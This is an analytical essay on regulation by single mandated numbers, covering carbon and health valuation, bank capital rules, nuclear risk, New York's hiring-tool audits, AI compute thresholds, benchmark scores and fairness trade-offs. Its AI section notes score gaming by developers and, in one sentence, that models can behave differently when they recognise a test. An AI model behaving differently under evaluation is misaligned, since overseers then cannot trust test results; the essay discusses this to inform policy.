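In May 2025 the second Trump administration stopped using the social cost of carbon almost entirely. Jeffrey Clark, the acting head of OIRA, told agencies they would need to put a dollar value on greenhouse gas emissions in "few to none" of their decisions. Clark (2025), in *Guidance Implementing Section 6 of Executive Order 14154*, also told agencies not to convert emissions into dollars even where appeals courts require them to estimate the quantity. The guidance ended the Biden-era value of $190 per tonne (Chemnick 2025, *White House bars agencies from using social cost of carbon*), and the government no longer maintains a uniform estimate.

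Clark argued that dollar figures for climate damage were too uncertain to set against "more concrete" costs. Among other things, he cited doubts about whether human emissions were changing the climate, how fast the world economy would grow and which discount rate to use. But a benefit without a dollar value counts as zero when costs and benefits are totaled.

### The EPA stops pricing cleaner air

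The EPA gave a similar reason on 12 January 2026 when, in its economic analysis of a rule for new gas turbines, it stopped putting a money value on the health benefits of reducing fine particles and ozone. EPA (2026) argued that its past estimates had given the public "a false sense of precision". It criticised its habit of publishing single figures instead of ranges, and its shortcut of using one national average for the benefit of removing a tonne of pollution, however many people lived nearby. It also doubted the estimates for places where the air already met federal standards. The agency said it would keep estimating tonnes of pollution and would return to dollar values once it trusted the modelling, but it gave no date for this.

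Fine particles had been contentious for years because reducing them often accounted for most of the benefits of rules aimed at something else. In 2011 the EPA estimated that its mercury rule for power plants would cost $9.6 billion a year. The benefits of less mercury that it could price came to at most $6 million a year, while the total benefits were $37 billion to $90 billion, mostly from reducing fine particles. In 2020 the first Trump administration argued that these extra benefits should not count towards the case for the rule.

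Hubbell and Krupnick reject that argument. They say a good analysis counts every important effect, whether or not the agency intended it. For example, the 55-mile-an-hour speed limit of 1974 was meant to save fuel but also reduced road deaths. They also dispute the EPA's account of its past. The agency had published ranges and tested alternative assumptions for decades, and scientific panels had repeatedly reviewed its methods. Those panels found that fine particles cause early deaths and that the evidence supports a risk that continues below the legal standard, although the size of the effect is less certain there.

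The turbine analysis shows how one-sided the new practice can be. The EPA still estimated costs in dollars, rounded to three significant figures. At a 3% discount rate, it estimated that stricter limits for some turbines would cost $19.4 million and that looser limits for certain large, efficient ones would save $53.2 million to $106 million. It counted 30 years of fuel savings for each of the large turbines, but counted the costs of the stricter limits only through 2032. The EPA expected the rule to increase nitrogen oxide emissions slightly in its first year and to reduce them by 15 to 296 tons a year by 2032. It put no dollar value on the health effects, so readers can't compare them with the total for businesses to judge whether the rule does more good than harm.

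An EPA spokeswoman said that the agency still considered health. Newsday reports that Kip Viscusi, an economist who helped develop the government's method of valuing risks to life, called it "unprecedented" to value lives at zero and warned that doing so would undermine the case for all safety rules. Revesz, the former head of OIRA, told NPR that benefits are easier to ignore without a dollar figure. Arnold & Porter was less concerned, because the change did not alter the legal test for the turbine limits. That point fairly corrects some of the headlines, but it understates the role of the figures in White House review and public argument.

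The best-known of those figures is the estimate that the 2024 standard for fine particles would bring up to $77 in health benefits per dollar of cost. The standard lowered the permitted annual average from 12 micrograms per cubic metre to 9, and the EPA estimated that it would prevent up to 4,500 early deaths in 2032. The complaint about false precision is partly justified here, because the agency led with the top of the range. But the benefits would have to be 77 times smaller than that estimate to merely equal the costs. The EPA could have published the full range or a break-even calculation instead.

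The Trump administration asked a federal appeals court to throw out the EPA's 2024 soot standard. In June 2026 the court refused, and also rejected challenges from Republican states and business groups (Law360, *DC Circ. Preserves Biden-Era EPA Soot Rule*). In July another court ordered the EPA to decide by 6 February 2027 which areas meet the standard (Jones 2026, *EPA Air Standards and Public Health Risks*).

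## Do simple rules, several measures or judgement do better?

A government that gives up a mandated method still has to decide how much capital banks need, which medicines to buy and which rules to issue. The flaws of Value-at-Risk, the QALY and cost-benefit analysis don't show that a better method exists. Critics usually propose simpler rules, more expert judgement, or several measures in place of one. Researchers have tested all three to some extent, most thoroughly in banking.

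### Models and fixed charges at the same bank

In 2007 the second Basel accord extended the use of banks' internal models from trading to ordinary loans. Under the older fixed charge, a German bank held €8 of capital against each €100 of unsecured lending to almost any company. Under the new approach, the bank estimated the company's chance of defaulting within a year, and a formula turned that estimate into a capital charge.

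In *The limits of model-based regulation*, Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021) made use of how gradually Germany introduced this change. Of the 1,603 banks in their data, 45 chose to use models. Supervisors had to approve each model first, so these banks moved their loans to the new approach one portfolio at a time, over several years. In the meantime, a bank had some loans under models and others under fixed charges. It estimated default probabilities for both, but a low estimate reduced the capital required only for the loans under models.

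| Loans at the 45 banks, 2008–2012 | Predicted default rate | Actual default rate | Average interest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under models | 1.8% | 2.6% | 8.8% |
| Under fixed charges | 2.6% | 2.2% | 7.9% |

The two groups of loans went to different companies, so the researchers also compared loans to the same company from two of these banks, one under a model and the other under a fixed charge. Both banks were estimating the same risk of default, because a company that defaults on one loan normally counts as defaulting on all of them. Yet the estimates for loans under models were 22% to 29% lower.

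The gap was widest where a low estimate saved the most capital. Among the quarter of model loans that banks rated safest, the predicted default rate was 0.06% and the actual rate was 0.53%. At the actual rate, €100 of this lending would have required €6.10 of capital instead of €1.90. Across all the model loans, the banks would have needed another €34.7 billion of capital, 76% more than they did. Banks with less capital also gave lower estimates for the same company than better-capitalised banks.

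Part of this could have a fairly innocent explanation. A bank whose model is too optimistic about a company may offer it the best terms and win its business, so the bank ends up with the loans its model misjudged. The bias was worst in loans made after the reform, and banks did not lower their estimates for existing borrowers, which supports this explanation. But banks also charged more interest on these loans, which they would have had little reason to do if they believed their own models. Behn and colleagues conclude that banks exploited their discretion, but do not allege fraud.

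This evidence doesn't quite show that fixed charges work better. The more cautious predictions in the table also came from banks' own models, and the main difference was that no capital depended on them. The approved models were slightly better at identifying which companies would default, although their estimates were too low overall. A fixed charge doesn't use that information, so it is the same for safe and risky companies. The study also did not weigh the missing capital against possible benefits, such as the extra lending by banks that used models.

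### A plain leverage ratio

The simplest capital rule is a leverage ratio, which divides a bank's capital by its total assets without adjusting for risk. *The dog and the frisbee* (Haldane and Madouros, 2012) compared it with the usual risk-weighted ratio, which counts risky assets more heavily. The sample was about 100 banks with more than $100 billion of assets each at the end of 2006. In the crisis, 37 of them failed or needed a government rescue. These banks' leverage ratios had averaged 1.2 percentage points lower than the survivors', a big difference given that the later Basel minimum was only 3%. Their risk-weighted ratios had not been significantly different.

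One possible reason is that complicated models need more data than is available. Haldane and Madouros generated artificial share prices from a known formula, then fitted models of varying complexity to them. With less than about two years of daily prices, a simple model forecast volatility better than a model with the same form as the formula, because there was too little data to estimate all of the larger model's terms. The VaR rule required only one year of data.

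However, the ranking reversed among some 8,500 American banks, most of them small. The risk-weighted ratio helped to predict the 442 failures among them, but the leverage ratio did not reliably do so. Small banks may be simple enough for risk weights to work well. Or the leverage ratio may have become a weaker predictor because American regulators already enforced a leverage requirement, which gave banks a reason to buy riskier assets.

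Buckmann, Gallego Marquez and colleagues (2021) found a similar reversal among 76 large banks. Outside North America, the leverage ratio predicted failure better than the risk-weighted ratio. In North America, where regulators already limited leverage, the risk-weighted ratio did better. Since all these banks were large, Goodhart's law seems a more likely explanation than size, although North American banks may also have faced different risks. But size may matter too. In *Predicting bank failures*, Yang studied 417 failures between 2008 and 2012 and found that the leverage ratio was the better predictor for large banks, while both ratios mattered for small ones.

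The main objection to a leverage ratio is that, used alone, it rewards banks for holding riskier assets. At a 3% minimum, a bank needs $3 of capital for $100 of government bonds that pay 2%, and the same $3 for $100 of company bonds that pay 6%. The United States introduced a leverage limit in 1981. By 1987 Paul Volcker, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, was complaining that such standards encouraged some banks to cut their safe holdings. Regulators turned to risk weights and, after banks exploited those, brought in a new leverage limit.

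Choi, Holcomb and Morgan (2018), in *Bank Leverage Limits and Regulatory Arbitrage*, tested the objection on that new limit. They compared the 15 large American banks subject to the limit with the 18 next largest. After regulators settled the details in September 2014, more than three years before the limit took effect, the covered banks bought riskier securities. The average yield on their securities rose by about 0.4 percentage points relative to the other banks. But the banks the limit constrained most also increased their capital, and overall bank risk did not rise. Grill, Lang and Smith, in *The Leverage Ratio, Risk Taking and Bank Stability*, reached a more favourable conclusion for Europe, estimating that extra capital would more than make up for slightly riskier behaviour.

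So the objection is right about the direction of the effect, but the effect seems modest. The American banks also had to meet risk-weighted requirements, however, which limited how much risk they could take, so their behaviour is weak evidence of what banks would do under a leverage ratio alone. Haldane and Madouros accepted the objection and wanted regulators to give the two ratios more equal weight.

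More recent evidence is less favourable to simple rules. Ellis, Giannetti and Jotikasthira (2026), in *The Stringency and Complexity of Post Crisis Bank Regulation*, used a language model to rank changes in bank rules in 21 countries by strictness and complexity. A measure of systemic risk fell by about 22% in the two years after changes that made the rules both stricter and more complex. The improvement faded within a year when changes made the rules stricter but not more complex, perhaps because banks found ways around them. The researchers call their evidence preliminary, and governments may choose complex rules in different circumstances from simple ones.

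### Formulas against experts

Haldane and Madouros also wanted fewer but more experienced supervisors, with more freedom to use their judgement. Psychologists have compared expert judgement with formulas for decades, in tasks such as diagnosing patients or predicting which prisoners will reoffend. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) combined the results of 136 such studies and found that the formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. The formulas did substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, and the experts did in only 6% to 16%. *The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project* (2006) covered 67 studies of mental health practitioners and also found that statistical methods were somewhat more accurate.

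People seem to be good at gathering information but worse at combining it. A public authority could therefore let experts judge the evidence on each point, then combine their judgements with a formula.

These studies are strong evidence that formulas reduce honest error, but much weaker evidence about gaming, because the people whose behaviour the formulas predicted were mostly not trying to manipulate the result. Patients with depression rarely know that a formula exists or how it weights each symptom, whereas a bank knows its capital formula exactly and employs specialists to lower the result. A fixed formula uses the same inputs even when someone is manipulating them, but an expert who suspects manipulation can ask for different evidence.

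Experts can also miss manipulation. German supervisors approved the credit models that understated defaults. Behn and colleagues note that the supervisors assessed models one at a time, so a general bias was hard to detect, and did not see the interest rates that suggested banks knew the risk was higher than the models estimated. The supervisors may also have been too close to the banks, but the study could not establish this. More discretion would have helped only if the supervisors had also had better information and been willing to challenge the banks.

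### Several measures at once

Several measures can be harder to game than one, because improving one often worsens another. For example, a bank that buys risky bonds to earn more under a leverage limit also raises its risk-weighted capital requirement.

Buckmann and colleagues tested a rule that flagged a bank if it fell below a minimum on any of three measures: the leverage ratio, the risk-weighted ratio, and a ratio comparing a bank's stable funding with its long-term needs. They looked for the minimums that would have caught a given share of the banks that later failed, with the fewest false alarms. To catch 85%, a regulator using only the leverage ratio would have needed a minimum of 5%, and one using only the risk-weighted ratio would have needed 9%. A regulator using all three measures could have lowered those minimums to about 4.2% and 5.5%, with a looser one for funding. When the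 aim was to catch fewer than 80% of failures, the leverage ratio alone did as well as the three together.

The researchers chose these minimums knowing which banks had failed, and most of the banks were not yet subject to all three requirements, so a real rule would probably do worse. Extra measures also don't help if managers ignore them, as they did when JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office breached all five of its risk limits.

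The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission combines a calculated risk with safeguards that do not depend on the calculation. To calculate the risk, engineers list the events that could start an accident and multiply the frequency of each by the chance that the safety systems then fail. Suppose a pipe bursts once in 1,000 years and each of two cooling systems has a 1 in 100 chance of failing. If the systems fail independently, a burst damages the reactor core once in 10 million years. If there is also a 1 in 1,000 chance that a single fault disables both, core damage becomes about eleven times as likely.

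The first large American study of this kind, published in 1975, was useful for finding weak points, but its overall estimate was unreliable. Reviewers found that it had greatly understated the uncertainty in its results, and in January 1979 the commission withdrew its support for the study's summary. Two months later a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down after a stuck valve and mistakes by operators. The study had identified small leaks and human error as potentially more dangerous than the large pipe breaks that worried regulators most.

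In 1995 the commission decided to use such calculations more widely, but as a complement to its older engineering requirements. Under guidance it issued in 1998, an operator that wanted to change its plant's licence had to show that any increase in risk would be small. The commission counted an increase in the chance of core damage as very small if it was below one in a million per year, and would not normally consider a change that raised the chance by more than one in 100,000 per year. The operator also had to keep adequate safety margins, preserve several independent barriers against a release of radiation, and monitor the results, so a low risk estimate was not enough to justify removing a barrier. The commission reasoned that calculations leave out accidents nobody has imagined and deal poorly with human error and shared faults.

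Some engineers object that nobody has defined how many barriers are enough, so the commission can keep demanding expensive protection that adds little safety. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group, argued in 2000 that the risk calculations were poor, partly because they assumed that plants met safety requirements that some were breaking. An incident at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio supported this concern. In late 2001 the commission's staff let the plant postpone an inspection for several weeks, partly because of a risk estimate. When the plant shut down in 2002, workers found that acid had eaten through the reactor's steel lid, leaving only a thin lining. Congress's audit office later judged the estimate flawed.

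Barriers can also be less independent than they look. At Fukushima in 2011, one tsunami disabled the backup power for several reactors. Nobody can say how many accidents the commission's approach has prevented, because meltdowns are too rare. The United States has had none at a commercial plant since Three Mile Island, but 16 of those years came before the 1995 decision.

### The three mandates compared

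| | Value-at-Risk | QALY threshold | Cost-benefit analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who calculates | The bank | Usually the drug company | The agency proposing the rule |
| Who checks | Supervisors, helped by daily backtesting | An independent academic group and NICE's committee | OIRA, and sometimes courts |
| How soon errors show | Within months for ordinary losses, often only in a crisis for extreme ones | Years later, if ever | Often years later, and agencies rarely look |
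| How binding the number is | It sets required capital by formula | It creates a presumption, and the committee decides | It varies with the statute |
| Who can change the method | The Basel Committee and national regulators | NICE, but ministers can set the threshold | The president and the budget office, within the law |

In all three, whoever calculates the number usually has a stake in it. Gaming was easiest to find where that party could choose among several defensible assumptions and gained immediately from a favourable one. The German loans are the best evidence for this, because the same banks predicted defaults without a downward bias when the predictions did not affect their capital requirements. Long forecasts also left room for convenient assumptions, as in the Army Corps' study of the Mississippi locks. Independent recalculation and the committees' discretion seem to have helped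 NICE, but they did not stop patients and politicians from winning exceptions.

Three cases are too few to show which of these features matters most. The bank rule gave the number the most automatic effect and also let the bank produce it, so comparing it with NICE cannot separate the effects of these two features. The cases also do not show which method was gamed most, because researchers can count a bank's daily losses but not the QALYs a drug actually added. All three methods lasted for decades, and those that governments abandoned early may have had worse problems.

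## Which AI rules already rest on one number, and what has happened?

AI rules that rest on one number are too new to judge by decades of results. New York City became the first jurisdiction to require bias audits of commercial hiring software only in July 2023. The city measures how a hiring tool treats different groups of applicants, while the European Union and California measure how much computing a developer used to train a model. Few laws so far depend on a model's score in a test of its abilities, but buyers and investors already use such scores, and legislators who want to regulate ability directly will be tempted to use them too.

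### New York's ratio for hiring tools

New York's Local Law 144 covers software that scores or screens people for a job or a promotion. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the audit and tell candidates about the tool.

The auditor first calculates each group's selection rate, the share of its applicants whom the tool moves forward, and then compares the groups:

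impact ratio = a group's selection rate ÷ the selection rate of the most selected group.

If the tool selects 30% of women and 50% of men, the impact ratio for women is 0.30 ÷ 0.50 = 0.6. The auditor repeats this for race and ethnicity, and for combinations of sex and race.

Federal guidelines from 1978 treat a ratio below four-fifths, or 0.8, as evidence that a hiring procedure disadvantages a group. In the example, the tool would have to select 40% of women to reach 0.8. Because this is a rule of thumb, an employer with a lower ratio can still defend a procedure that is relevant to the job, and one with a higher ratio can still lose in court. Local Law 144 only requires the ratio to be reported and sets no minimum, but lawyers and regulators know the federal guideline, so 0.8 serves as a threshold in practice.

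The ratio is unreliable for small groups. In a worked example in *The Rules of the City of New York*, a tool selects 215 of 412 white men and 7 of 17 Native American women, which gives the women a ratio of 0.79. Selecting one more of these women would have raised the ratio to 0.90. Auditors may therefore leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, but they must still publish the group's selection rate. The exclusion is statistically reasonable, but in this example it would remove the only ratio below 0.8.

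For tools that give scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median, even if the employer interviews only the top scorers. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median. The ratio of the two shares is 1. If the employer then interviews the top 20, and they are 15 men and 5 women, the ratio of the women's interview rate to the men's is 0.33, but the audit need not show it. Even a ratio of 1 at every stage would not settle whether the tool is fair, because definitions of fairness can conflict.

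### What employers published

In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers for audits and notices in autumn 2023, a few months after the law took effect. The students acted as job seekers and spent up to half an hour on each employer. The researchers also wrote to the employers, and found 18 audits and 13 notices in total.

The study can't show that most employers were breaking the law, because the law applies only if an employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule other evidence, including a human decision. A firm that ranks candidates by the score must therefore publish an audit, but a firm whose recruiters use the same software and give the score and the CV equal weight does not have to. Each employer decides for itself whether the law covers its use of the tool,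 and the law provides no formal way to challenge that decision.

A missing audit might mean that the employer has no such tool, that it thinks the law does not cover its tool, or that it is ignoring the law. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because outsiders cannot tell which is true. Of the 26 employers that completed their survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One said it used these tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for jobs in New York. The sample came mainly from firms that hire Cornell University graduates, so employers of lower-paid workers may behave differently.

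Employers' discretion probably also affected which results the public saw. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published audits were below 0.8. Yet auditors interviewed for a companion study thought that many, perhaps most, tools on the market would fall below 0.8. Several of these auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then did not publish it.

The city can fine those clients up to $1,500 a day for a violation, or $547,500 over a year, but a published ratio of 0.6 could help rejected applicants or federal officials bring a much more expensive case. One employer took down an audit that showed two ratios below 0.8, although it may have stopped using the tool. Selective publication is the most plausible explanation, but Wright and colleagues could not prove that employers were hiding bad results.

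*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025), a larger study, collected 116 audits published up to November 2024 and found that 53% contained at least one ratio below 0.8. This result and the earlier one conflict less than they seem to, because an audit in the city's format has 23 ratios. If 2.3% of ratios were low, as in the earlier study, and the low ones were randomly distributed, about 42% of audits would contain at least one. Employers evidently publish some unfavourable numbers. But the larger study found audits for only about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies, nearly all of which use software to manage applications.

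They also found that many of the published ratios could be badly wrong. In 83% of the audits, some applicants had not given their race or sex, and the calculation left them out. The researchers worked out how much this could matter by assuming that all the missing applicants belonged to one group:

- lowest selection rate = selected ÷ (applicants + missing)
- highest selection rate = (selected + missing) ÷ (applicants + missing).

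In the city's example, the tool selects 170 of 390 Black applicants, a ratio of 0.84, and another 250 people are missing from the data. If all 250 were Black, the ratio could range from 0.51, if the tool rejected them all, to 1.27, if it selected them all. Under this assumption, 70% of the published ratios could really be below 0.8. The researchers accept that the assumption is extreme, and when they assumed instead that the missing applicants had the same mix of groups as the others, the figure fell to 28%.

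Auditors can also choose which data to use. They may combine records from several employers that use the same tool, so an employer's published audit may contain little or no information about its own hiring. Cen and Alur (2024) note in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that auditors may leave out particular periods if they disclose it. Where real records are too scarce, auditors may use test data. In at least one case the "scores" came from a random number generator, and a calculation like that can follow the formula but reveal nothing about the tool.

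The city did little to check compliance. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) recounts that the New York State Comptroller, the state's auditor, called enforcement "ineffective" in December 2025. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, relied on complaints, but 75% of the auditors' test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department. The department had found one problem in 32 companies' published audits, where the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible ones.

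The department agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations. It now has a new head, more staff and a larger budget, and WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) warns companies to expect tougher enforcement, including on automated decisions. Better enforcement should catch employers that publish defective audits, but those that publish nothing will be harder to catch, because the department would have to find out how much weight their recruiters really give to a score.

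The federal guidelines that give the ratio much of its force may be repealed. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded in June that these guidelines, which contain the four-fifths rule, rest on an unconstitutional reading of the Civil Rights Act. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces that act in the workplace, then moved to repeal them. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the proposal had gone to the White House for review. According to the National Law Review, the commission's agenda listed a final version for November 2026 and repeal from January 2027.

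Repeal would leave Local Law 144 in force, since the city's formula does not depend on the guideline. If employers had less to fear from federal officials, they might publish more low ratios, and they would have less reason to replace the tools that produce them. Neither effect is certain, because the Justice Department's opinion does not bind courts and rejected applicants can still sue.

### Computing power as an early warning

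A regulator cannot test a model that does not exist yet. But a developer planning a large language model can estimate how much computing its training will take, using a standard approximation:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens.

Parameters are the numbers in a model that training adjusts, and tokens are the fragments of text the model learns from. Training a model with 300 billion parameters on 6 trillion tokens takes about 1.1 × 10^25 operations, or 11 followed by 24 zeros.

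That is slightly above the threshold in the EU's AI Act, which presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer must then notify the European Commission, test the model for serious risks and reduce them, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The developer may argue that its model does not belong in this category but carries the burden of proof, as the consultancy Tech Jacks Solutions explains. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, for example because of its test results or number of users. Like NICE's threshold, this one creates a presumption and leaves room for judgement.

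California set its line ten times higher, at 10^26 operations, in a law that took effect in January 2026. Developers above that line with annual revenue over $500 million must publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. The developer of a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations therefore has extra duties in Europe but not in California. In Congress, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill in 2025, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, that would also use 10^26. It would require developers above the line to put their systems through a federal testing programme before release, and would leave the Department of Energy to design the tests.

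These thresholds are crude, but there is a good case for using them as a first filter. Among models built at about the same time with similar methods, those trained with more computing tend to be more capable. Heavy computing is also fairly hard to hide, since it shows up in chips, electricity and cloud bills. The thresholds also spare small developers, because reaching them is expensive. If a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, 10^25 operations cost about $14 million and 10^26 about $140 million.

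The consequences of an error also differ from those in banking. A bank's VaR determined how much capital it held. In these AI rules, the number mainly determines which developers must look for risks and report on them. If a harmless model falls above the line, its developer does some unnecessary work. It is more serious if a dangerous model falls below the line, because it may escape the checks altogether.

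That mistake becomes more likely as training methods improve. Suppose the computing needed for a given level of ability halves every eight months. A model that needs 2 × 10^25 operations today would need only 5 × 10^24 in sixteen months, which is half the European threshold. As developers' budgets grow, more models that are unremarkable will also exceed the threshold. It can then miss some dangerous models while covering many ordinary ones, and moving it in either direction makes one of these problems worse.

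A count of training operations also leaves out the computing that a model uses while it answers, and some models do much better when they can work on a problem for longer. A developer can also train a small model on a larger one's answers, which may give it abilities that would otherwise have taken far more computing. The Lucas critique applies here as well, because the link between computing and ability comes from years when developers had no legal reason to stay below a particular figure.

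A developer might stop training at 9.9 × 10^24 operations, just below the European threshold, and outsiders would struggle to notice because many companies do not publish their training figures. Tech Jacks Solutions put the number of models above the threshold at 12 in April 2026, using data from the research group Epoch AI.

By then the threshold already looked outdated. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models would probably cross it in the coming months. Experts and EU governments had urged the European Commission to update the threshold, but the Commission had not committed to doing so, although the rules were due to become enforceable in August. One reason to hesitate is that developers plan large training runs well in advance and want to know which duties will apply. California addressed the risk of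 outdated definitions by requiring a state agency to review them every year from 2027, but the agency can only recommend changes.

### Test scores

A test of what a model can do measures what regulators care about more directly than the amount of computing used to train the model does. But a score also depends on which version of the model the developer submits and how the tester runs it.

Chatbot Arena, a popular public ranking, rates models by user votes. A user asks a question and picks the better of two answers from unnamed models. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that companies could enter several private versions of a model at once without having to release them or reveal which were theirs. Meta had tested 43, including 16 on a separate ranking for models that handle images.

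Publishing only the highest rating can raise a company's score even if none of the versions it tested is better than the others. Suppose 27 versions, the number Meta tested on the main ranking, all have a true rating of 1,300, and their measured ratings vary by chance with a standard deviation of 10 points. The highest of the 27 will average about 1,320, which gives the company an average advantage of about 20 points over an equally good rival that enters only one version. A delivery firm can gain in much the same way by trying three noise formulas and filing the lowest result.

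Companies have an innocent reason to test many versions: they want to find out what users like. If the versions differ in quality, part of the winner's lead is genuine, and a fresh round of votes on the winner alone would show how much. Some of the researchers worked for Cohere, which competes with the companies they criticised. But the objection to private testing doesn't depend on anyone's motives, because a reader cannot interpret one rating without knowing how many others the company discarded.

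Scores also vary with how the tester runs the model. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small interactive puzzles whose rules players must discover by trial and error. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), its designers wanted tasks that are easy for people but hard for AI, and that require exploration, planning and memory. The scoring compares how efficiently people and models act. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reported that when the test came out in March 2026, people could solve every puzzle and the best models scored under 1%.

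Later in 2026, OpenAI's announcement *GPT-6 Astra* reported a score of 99.9% for the model of that name. According to the software company MindStudio, that run used an adapter that let the model keep its reasoning from one step to the next.

Suppose a law requires extra safeguards for any model that scores at least 90% on a test, and a model scores 70% without an adapter and 95% with one. The model would be subject to the law only if it were tested with the adapter.

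An adapted setup can be legitimate. If a product normally keeps its reasoning from one step to the next, a test that lets it do so may be more realistic. MindStudio objected that OpenAI compared the 99.9% with the scores of older models tested under less favourable conditions. To find out the most a model can do, a regulator should prefer the setup that brings out its best performance, but comparing companies requires the same setup for all of them. A single published score cannot serve both purposes if the two setups give different results.

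A legislature that wrote an AI test score into a statute might also find that every leading model had passed it before the statute took effect. In March 2026 a threshold of 50% on ARC-AGI-3 would have seemed remote, but before the end of the year OpenAI reported almost twice that, although with an adapter. NICE's range and the $100 million line for American regulations became outdated slowly enough for people to argue about them at length.

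A model that does well on one test may also do less well at other work. GPT-6 Astra came close to a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3, but MindStudio reports a score of only about 58% on Terminal Bench 4.0, which tests long, multi-step work at a computer's command line. The team behind ARC-AGI-3 has cautioned that a near-perfect score does not prove general intelligence.

Averaging many tests would not necessarily solve this. Two models could have the same average on tests with short, definite answers, yet one could be much better at picking out the important findings when an employer asks for a research report. A rule based on the average would treat them as equals. Models can also behave differently when they recognise a test, so their scores may not predict what they will do in use.

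## Can a formal definition of fairness or welfare be made compulsory?

A mandated method can fail because it measures its target badly, as when a VaR figure understates a bank's risk. Better data or a better formula can reduce that problem. The method can also fail because people disagree about what the target should be, as they did over whether American regulators should count climate damage abroad.

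A legislature can make almost any definition of fairness or welfare compulsory. But some reasonable definitions conflict, so whichever one it picks, some people will have good grounds to object.

### Why a risk score cannot be fair in every sense

Suppose a court uses a tool that flags defendants who are likely to reoffend. 50 of 100 people reoffend in group A and 20 of 100 in group B. In both groups, the tool flags 80% of reoffenders, and 80% of the people it flags reoffend.

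| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffenders | 50 | 20 |
| Reoffenders flagged | 40 | 16 |
| Everyone flagged | 50 | 20 |
| Non-reoffenders flagged | 10 of 50 (20%) | 4 of 80 (5%) |

A judge could call the tool fair, because flagged people are equally likely to reoffend in either group. But among people who would not reoffend, those in group A are four times as likely as those in group B to be flagged.

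Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives the formula behind this conflict:

share of non-reoffenders flagged = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *v*)/*v* × *c*

Here *p* is the share of the group who reoffend (the base rate), *v* is the share of flags that are right, and *c* is the share of reoffenders the tool catches. If *v* and *c* are the same for both groups, only *p*/(1 − *p*) differs. It is 1 for group A and 0.25 for group B. A better tool lowers both error rates, but group A's is still four times group B's. With *v* and *c* at 95%, the error rates are 5% for group A and 1.25% for group B.

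The formula allows one exception, a tool whose flags are never wrong but which still misses some reoffenders. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, ruled it out with a more general proof about tools that give each person a probability of reoffending. They set three conditions. Scores must match actual reoffending rates in each group, so that 30% of the people who score 30% reoffend. The average score for reoffenders must be the same in both groups, and so must the average score for non-reoffenders.

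The algebra is short. Call the average score *x* for reoffenders and *y* for non-reoffenders. If scores mean what they say, each group's average score equals its base rate:

- group A: 0.5*x* + 0.5*y* = 0.5
- group B: 0.2*x* + 0.8*y* = 0.2.

The only solution is *x* = 1 and *y* = 0, so the tool must predict everyone's behaviour perfectly. If the base rates were equal, the two equations would be identical and an imperfect tool could satisfy them. The proof doesn't depend on how the scores are produced, so it applies equally to human judges. A court that stops using a formula still faces the conflict, but outsiders will find it harder to see.

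### The dispute over COMPAS

The best-known example is COMPAS, a commercial risk score that Broward County in Florida used when deciding whom to release before trial. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* compared the scores of more than 7,000 defendants with their criminal records over the next two years. Among those who did not reoffend, the tool rated 45% of Black defendants as medium or high risk, compared with 23% of white defendants. Among those who reoffended, it rated 48% of white defendants as low risk, compared with 28% of Black defendants. ProPublica concluded that COMPAS was biased.

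Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, rejected this conclusion in its *Response to ProPublica*. It argued that a higher-risk rating was about equally reliable for both races, and ProPublica's own figures support that. Among defendants rated medium or high risk, 63% of Black defendants and 59% of white defendants reoffended.

The two sides relied on different definitions of fairness. In the data Chouldechova used, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. By the formula above, if the ratings had been equally reliable and had caught the same share of reoffenders in each group, this difference would have made the rate of wrongful flags about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants. The actual rate was 1.9 times as high, so the difference in base rates explains most of the gap. The rest arose because the tool also caught a larger share of Black reoffenders.

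The base rates may be wrong. "Reoffending" here means a new arrest, and if police arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct, the data exaggerate the difference between the groups. Better data could correct this, but the conflict would disappear only if the true rates were equal.

### What a fairness law could require

A law could require equal error rates. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that a separate cut-off for each group can achieve this, but a flag then no longer means the same thing in each group. If the tool in the example caught 80% of reoffenders and wrongly flagged 20% of everyone else in both groups, it would flag 32 people in group B, and only half of them would reoffend.

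Adding further requirements makes the problem worse. A law might also require the tool to flag the same share of each group, which is the idea behind New York's impact ratios. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) finds that when base rates differ, only random selection can satisfy both this requirement and equal error rates. Hiding group membership from the tool doesn't help either. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) finds that removing every trace of it, both overall and within each outcome class, also removes everything useful for prediction.

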